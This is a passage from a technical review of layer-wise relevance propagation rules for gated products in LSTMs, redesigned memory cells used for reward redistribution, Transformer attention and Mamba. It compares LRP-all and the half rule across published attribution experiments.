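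Their result holds for networks without products, but they also applied the method to an LSTM trained on film reviews, using ordinary gradients at the products. Poerner and colleagues describe a related 2017 paper by the same group, in which LRP did worse than occlusion and Gradient × Input in a word-removal test on an LSTM.

Arras and colleagues are right to reject these LSTM results, since LRP by definition has to conserve relevance. But Ancona and colleagues had also found a separate problem with sigmoid activations, for which LRP gave no meaningful explanations even in image classifiers without products. They suspected that the cause was large values of the ratio $f(z)/z$. A sigmoid is 0.5 at zero, so at $z = 0.01$ its ratio is about 50, while its derivative is only 0.25. For tanh, which is zero at zero, the ratio stays below 1.

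The same problem can affect any product rule that gives relevance to gates, even if the rule conserves relevance. In the example LSTM cell from the first section, the output gate's weighted sum is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. The cell output has a relevance of 0.43, and LRP-half gives half of it to this gate. With a stabilizer of 0.001, the epsilon rule then assigns a relevance of about −106 to the current input and 106 to the previous output.

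LRP-all avoids this because no relevance enters the gates. Part of LRP-half's failure may therefore come from applying the epsilon rule inside the gate rather than from assigning relevance to gates. Neither experiment distinguishes between these explanations, and Arras and colleagues used no stabilizer in the arithmetic test.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Ancona and colleagues acknowledge that the 2017 rule for products makes LRP usable on LSTMs. They object that, with this rule, LRP no longer fits their simple formula and needs specially written code.

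### Tests by other groups

Because of the poor result with gradients, Poerner and colleagues treated gates as weights, which amounts to LRP-all. They therefore compared LRP-all with rival methods, but not with other product rules. In one task, subject–verb agreement, an LSTM reads an English sentence up to the verb and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. A good explanation should give the subject the highest relevance. In "the link provided by the editor above", for example, the top word should be "link", not "editor".

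When the prediction was correct, LRP and occlusion both picked the subject 86% of the time, and Gradient × Input picked it 73% of the time. Always picking the last word before the verb would have been right 66% of the time, and picking at random 27%. A word like "few" also indicates a plural, so the subject is not always the only valid clue. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods* (2025) applies the same task to Transformers.

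In the other task, Poerner and colleagues mixed sentences from newsgroup posts on different topics and checked whether the word ranked most relevant came from a post on the predicted topic. For the LSTM, LRP succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 60% for occlusion, 59% for Gradient × Input and 22% for random choice. These inputs contain whole sentences, so LRP's good results do not depend on deleting words.

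Results on a larger LSTM were less reassuring. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* applies LRP-all to a language model with two layers of 650 units. For simple sentences such as "The senators laugh", the model always predicted the right verb form, but the subject had the highest relevance in only 65% of cases. The only other word before the verb is "The", which is the same for singular and plural nouns. The paper treats such results as facts about the model, but they could also be errors of LRP, and it is hard to tell which in a trained network.

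Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, avoided this difficulty by setting all the weights of four small LSTMs by hand, so their workings are fully known. The networks solve their tasks perfectly. Hao tested LRP-all, occlusion, Gradient × Input and two other gradient methods, and each of the five methods failed on at least one network.

One network checks whether a string has more *a*s than *b*s. Its single memory cell adds about 0.46 for each *a* and subtracts it for each *b*. For the string *aabbb*, LRP-all gives relevance only to the last *b*. The cell state is zero after *aabb*, so the epsilon rule assigns the old state no relevance, which leaves none for the first four letters. Without a stabilizer, the previous section's memory cell formula would give every letter relevance of the same size in any state close to zero. When Hao moved the gates slightly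 away from 1, so that the counts no longer cancelled exactly, the blank explanations became much rarer.

LRP-all did best on a network that predicts the next closing bracket. It highlighted the matching opening bracket, while the gradient methods gave every input a relevance of zero because the network's tanh units were saturated. Saturation doesn't affect LRP, which passes relevance through activation functions unchanged. Occlusion found the right bracket only sometimes.

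The clearest evidence about gates comes from two networks that detect certain pairs of letters, such as an *a* followed at any distance by a *b*. In one of them, a *b* adds to a counter only if an earlier *a* has opened the input gate. LRP-all gives relevance to the *b* but not to the *a*, because the *a* affects the counter only through the gate. This omission hardly shows in a deletion test, since removing every such *b* also destroys the pairs. When letters were deleted in order of LRP relevance, no pairs were left after 64% of the string had been removed, compared with 66% for Gradient × Input, 96% for random deletion and 43% for the best possible order.

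The other network gives the same answers but clears its memory at every step, so all earlier letters act through the input gate. In this network, LRP-all gives relevance only to the last letter, and deletion by LRP relevance needs to remove 96% of the string, no better than random deletion. Gradient × Input does equally badly, while occlusion needs to remove only 53%. Hao did not try a product rule that gives relevance to gates.

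## When gates carry information: redesigned LSTMs, delayed rewards and Transformers

In Hao's letter-pair networks, LRP-all misses an input that acts only through a gate. Arras and colleagues had already met this problem in the last part of their chapter, where they simplify the LSTM to make relevance easier to trace and find that LRP-all misses an important event in the simplified network. Researchers who later extended LRP to Transformers and state space models faced the same choice of rules and have not agreed on which to use.

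### Three simpler memory cells

The chapter proposes three cells, each simpler than the one before. The first rests on nine assumptions, which fall into six groups by purpose:

| Purpose | Change to the standard LSTM |
|---|---|
| Keep early contributions at full size | The forget gate is always 1 |
| Prevent contributions from cancelling in memory | The cell input is always positive (a sigmoid multiplied by 2, 3 or 4), and the memory starts at zero |
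| Limit upward drift of the memory | The cell input has a bias of −1 to −5 and the input gate one of −1 to −4 |
| Let outside input enter in only one place | The cell input receives only the current input, and the gates receive only earlier cell outputs |
| Output nothing from an empty memory | The output function is a tanh multiplied by 1, 2 or 4, which is zero at zero |
| Bring in different cells at different times | The output gate may have a negative bias |

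The resulting equations are

$$z_t = a_g\,\sigma(W_z x_t + b_z), \qquad i_t = \sigma(U_i y_{t-1} + b_i), \qquad c_t = i_t \odot z_t + c_{t-1},$$
$$o_t = \sigma(U_o y_{t-1} + b_o), \qquad y_t = o_t \odot a_h \tanh(c_t).$$

The cell state can never decrease, so when a task involves evidence for and against something, the network has to store each kind in a separate cell.

The negative biases matter because a positive cell input adds to the cell state at every step, even when nothing happens. With $a_g = 2$, biases of zero and no other input, the state grows by 2 · 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.5 per step. After 100 steps it is 50, where tanh is flat and new events hardly change the output. With biases of −5 and −4, the state after 100 steps is about 0.02.

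However, these biases can reintroduce cancellation in the weighted sums. If the inputs contribute 5.1 to a sum and the bias contributes −5, the total is 0.1. Without a stabilizer, the epsilon rule then assigns 51 times the available relevance to the inputs and −50 times to the bias.

The second cell also drops the output gate, so that $y_t = a_h \tanh(c_t)$. An output gate can keep a stored event out of the output and let it through many steps later, and a forget gate can erase it. In both cases, a later input changes what an earlier one contributed. This conflicts with the Markov property, a standard assumption in reinforcement learning that the present state contains everything from the past that matters for what comes next.

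The third cell has no gates and adds up its inputs: $c_t = z_t + c_{t-1}$. It contains no products, so LRP needs no product rule. In a single layer, the final state is a sum with one term per input, and each term depends only on that input, so shuffling the sequence doesn't change the final state. Such a layer could not learn the subtraction task from the previous section. Arras and colleagues write that the cell can still solve sequential problems because the cell inputs can learn different biases and specialise on different time steps, but their equations don't support this for a single layer.

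Arras and colleagues expect the simplified LSTMs to solve the same problems as standard ones, perhaps with more memory cells, but they leave testing this to future work.

### Redistributing a delayed reward

The simpler cells were meant for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. If the whole reward arrives at the end of an episode, it is hard to determine which of the agent's actions led to it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore train an LSTM to predict an episode's total reward, called the return, from the sequence of states and actions. They then divide the return among the steps according to how much each contributed to the prediction.

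They prove that this redistribution leaves the best strategies unchanged, because every episode keeps its total reward. A bad redistribution can still slow learning. The best redistribution gives each step the change in expected return that it causes. For example, if the expected return is 2 before an action and 5 after it, the step receives 3. The expected future reward is always zero under this redistribution, so the agent can judge an action by its average immediate reward, without averaging over everything that might follow.

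In the chapter's example, an agent moves left or right along a one-dimensional grid. It has to collect as many coins as possible, but coins count only after it has picked up a moneybag, and the reward comes at the end. At each step, an LSTM with the second cell design receives four binary features: whether the agent has the moneybag, whether it has collected a coin, and one for each direction of movement. Arras and colleagues trained the LSTM to predict the return and then applied LRP with different rules for the product of the input gate and the cell input.

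LRP-all gives relevance to the coins but none to the moneybag. The network stores the moneybag in memory, and this affects the return only by opening the input gate of a coin counter. The redesigned cell makes this problem worse. In a standard LSTM, earlier outputs feed the cell input as well as the gates, so an earlier event can still receive some credit. In the redesigned cell, they feed only the gates, so LRP-all cannot credit any event for changing how the network treats a later one.

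LRP-prop and LRP-half both detect the moneybag and the moves that led to it. A little relevance stays in the cell, mainly at the input gate of the first time step. The memory is empty at that point, so there are no earlier outputs to receive the relevance, and the gate's bias absorbs it. This loss is easy to correct in reward redistribution, because Arjona-Medina and colleagues add any difference between the return and the distributed shares as an extra reward at the end.

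LRP-half and LRP-prop had failed on standard LSTMs, and the new design removes two likely causes. First, there is no forget gate, so LRP-half no longer halves the relevance at every step back through memory. Second, gate and signal are both positive, so they cannot cancel in the denominator of LRP-prop. If both sigmoids are 0.9 and $a_g = 2$, the signal is 1.8, and LRP-prop gives a third of the relevance to the gate and two-thirds to the signal. LRP-abs gives the same result because both values are positive. However, the split depends on the arbitrary constant $a_g$. With $a_g = 4$, the gate's share falls to a fifth.

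The deep Taylor argument for LRP-all doesn't apply here either. It assumes that the signal can be zero but the gate cannot, whereas here neither the signal nor the gate can be zero.

The evidence from the coin task is limited. Arras and colleagues show relevances for only two sequences, report no score over many episodes, and did not train an agent on the redistributed reward. The example shows that LRP-all can miss a decisive event, but it gives no reason to choose between LRP-prop and LRP-half.

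RUDDER's own results don't help here, because its final experiments did not use LRP. Arjona-Medina and colleagues considered three attribution methods: LRP, integrated gradients (which averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input), and the difference between the LSTM's consecutive predictions of the return. They preferred the last and used it throughout. With the other two, the reward for a step depends on what happens afterwards, which adds variance. Under LRP-half, for instance, the moneybag's credit would depend on how many coins the agent later collected. The difference method credits the moneybag with the coins that the network predicts when the agent picks it up.

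With this method, RUDDER learned much faster than standard algorithms on three artificial tasks with delayed rewards. It also learned faster than its baseline in 32 of 52 Atari games and reached a higher final score in 29. These results are good evidence for redistributing rewards, but they are not evidence for or against any product rule.

### Attention weights as gates

A Transformer has no memory cell, but its attention layers also multiply two quantities computed from the input. Each token receives a weighted sum of value vectors from the tokens it attends to. The layer computes the weights by comparing a query vector with key vectors and applying a softmax, which makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. The attention weight therefore acts as the gate and the value vector as the signal.

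In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) gave all the relevance to the values. They showed that Gradient × Input generally violates conservation in attention layers because the attention weights vary with the input. They therefore treated the weights as constants when computing the explanation, which turns attention into an ordinary weighted sum and leaves the queries with no relevance. This is LRP-all, and they cite the LSTM chapter as its theoretical justification.

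Layer normalization divides a vector by its standard deviation, which they also treat as a constant to restore conservation. Without this change, Gradient × Input loses nearly all the relevance. Normalization fixes the vector's length, so small changes in the input's scale have almost no effect on the output.

The chapter's derivation suits attention better than it suits the LSTM in one respect. A value vector doesn't pass through a tanh before the multiplication, so the first-order term of the Taylor expansion matches the relevance exactly. But the derivation still assigns no relevance to the attention weights, which determine which tokens a Transformer uses. A token that only redirects attention therefore gets no relevance through those weights, just as the moneybag gets none through the LSTM's gates.

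Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, objected to treating attention weights as constants for this reason and adopted the half rule, which they call uniform. Half of the relevance goes to the value vectors, and the other half goes to the attention weights and then through the softmax to the queries and keys. In tests on LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision Transformers, they found AttnLRP's explanations more faithful than those of existing methods.

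The softmax needs its own rule, and AttnLRP uses Gradient × Input, which does not conserve relevance. The usual justification is that a softmax has a positive output even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output behaves like a bias and can absorb relevance.

### Both rules by backpropagation

Both rules can be computed with standard backpropagation if the software treats part of each product as a constant, although Ancona and colleagues had complained that LRP needs special code for products. Holding the gate constant gives LRP-all. The derivative of $z_g z_s$ with respect to the signal is still $z_g$, so Gradient × Input gives the signal the full relevance of the product. The gate gets none because its gradient is zero.

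For the half rule, hold half of the product constant:

$$\hat{z} = \tfrac{1}{2} z_a z_b + \left[\tfrac{1}{2} z_a z_b\right]_{\text{const}} .$$

The value of $\hat{z}$ is still $z_a z_b$, so the network's output does not change. But only the first term has a derivative. If $f$ is the output, then

$$R_a = z_a \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_a} = z_a \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} z_b \frac{\partial f}{\partial \hat{z}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \hat{z}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial \hat{z}} = \tfrac{1}{2} R_{\hat{z}} ,$$

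and the same holds for $z_b$. In a network that only multiplies 2 by 3, each factor now gets 3, where plain Gradient × Input would give each of them 6.

In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) proved that AttnLRP's rules for products and softmax can run this way. Their implementation was about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original AttnLRP software.

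### Mamba uses both rules

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, had already used the same device for Mamba. Its state space component resembles an LSTM cell:

$$h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t .$$

Here $\bar{A}_t$ determines how much of the old state is kept, $\bar{B}_t$ what enters it and $C_t$ what leaves it, and all three depend on the input. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues treat them as constants, as LRP-all does with the gates of an LSTM. Each Mamba block then multiplies the component's output by a further gate, and they apply the half rule to this multiplication.

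They also tested the alternatives for this last gate with everything else unchanged. The deletion test again measures the gap between two curves of the model's score, one for deleting the least relevant inputs first and one for deleting the most relevant first. A larger gap is better.

| Treatment of the block's gate | Film reviews | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Half rule | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| No correction, so relevance doubles | 1.721 | 4.022 |
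| Gate held constant (LRP-all) | 1.577 | 3.592 |

This is the cleanest comparison of product rules outside LSTMs, and LRP-all comes last, even behind the version that violates conservation. One possible explanation is that Mamba's gate works differently from an LSTM's. It is a weighted sum of the input multiplied by the sigmoid of that sum, so it can grow far beyond 1 and carry information of its own.

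When the state space parameters were not held constant, the scores fell to 0.577 and 0.144, by far the largest drop in the study. That test used the plain gradient instead and did not try the half rule. The half rule would probably do badly over long sequences, because it would halve relevance repeatedly, as it does in an LSTM's memory. The block's gate doesn't cause this problem because relevance passes through it only once per block, however long the text.

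### Comparing the rules on Transformers

For Transformers, Arras, Puri and colleagues compared the two versions of LRP on about 28,500 Wikipedia sentences, using the subject–verb agreement task that Poerner and colleagues had used for LSTMs. Each sentence has at least one noun of the opposite grammatical number between its subject and verb. The methods explain the difference between the model's scores for the singular and plural verb forms. They are evaluated by mean reciprocal rank, where a sentence counts 1 if the subject has the highest relevance, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on.

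The comparison also includes ALTI-Logit, a 2023 method that likewise treats attention weights as constants but does not trace relevance back through the feed-forward layers.

| Model | LRP (constant weights) | AttnLRP (half rule) | ALTI-Logit | Gradient × Input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.637 | 0.705 | – | 0.316 | 0.149 |
| BERT-large | 0.521 | 0.580 | – | 0.249 | 0.149 |
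| GPT2-small | 0.706 | 0.634 | 0.808 | 0.353 | 0.360 |
| GPT2-XL | 0.754 | 0.658 | 0.852 | 0.408 | 0.360 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.533 | 0.814 | 0.623 | 0.407 | 0.326 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.622 | 0.764 | 0.557 | 0.413 | 0.326 |

Gradient × Input, which matched LRP-all on the arithmetic task, performs close to random on GPT-2. Neither LRP version is better on every model. The half rule is ahead on BERT and far ahead on Llama, but both methods with constant weights beat it on GPT-2. Arras, Puri and colleagues say they can't yet explain this.

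The table also does not isolate the effect of the product rule. AttnLRP propagates relevance through the softmax and LRP does not, so a difference between them could come from either the product rule or the softmax rule. The choice of rule may also matter in Llama's feed-forward layers, which contain gated products that BERT and GPT-2 lack.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic objection to the half rule, that its result depends on the order of multiplication even though the order doesn't change the function. Suppose the output is 2 · 3 · 4 = 24. If the network computes (2 · 3) · 4, the half rule assigns 6, 6 and 12 to the three factors. If it computes 2 · (3 · 4), they receive 12, 6 and 6.

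LRP-half splits relevance equally between a gate and its signal, so the signal's share depends on how the network groups its multiplications. A signal that passes three forget gates one after another keeps an eighth of the relevance, but it would keep half if the network multiplied the gates together first. LRP-all gives the signal all the relevance in either case, but someone has to decide beforehand which factor is the signal.

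You et al. also compared both methods with leave-one-out scores, a form of occlusion. On BERT models trained on film reviews, constant weights agreed with these scores better than AttnLRP did, mainly because of the middle and late layers. In early layers, the half rule may work better. They suspect that AttnLRP's lower agreement is partly due to the softmax rule, which still spreads relevance over the tokens when all of them get equal attention by default.

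So on BERT, AttnLRP is better at finding the subject and worse at matching leave-one-out. The second result should count for less when the model multiplies values, because leave-one-out scores don't show how to divide a product among its factors. In the example above, removing any one of the three factors reduces the output by 24, so the scores add up to 72 instead of 24.

### Later variants

Newer work has mostly built on AttnLRP rather than reconsidering how to propagate relevance through products. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) also attributes relevance to token positions, which Transformers represent with positional encodings. It argues that earlier LRP methods for Transformers ignored these encodings, which breaks conservation and loses the relevance that belongs to position.

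*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches LRP rules to the individual operations in a network's computation graph, so the method does not need new rules for each layer type. The graph does not mark which factor of a multiplication is the gate, so a symmetric rule such as the half rule is easier to apply than LRP-all.

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) used AttnLRP in its Gradient × Input form to measure how strongly each input variable affects a forecast. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) adopted AttnLRP's rules for multimodal language models.

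Arras, Puri and colleagues suggest extending their agreement test to state space models and xLSTM. xLSTM would be a hard case for the half rule because it keeps the LSTM's forget gates.
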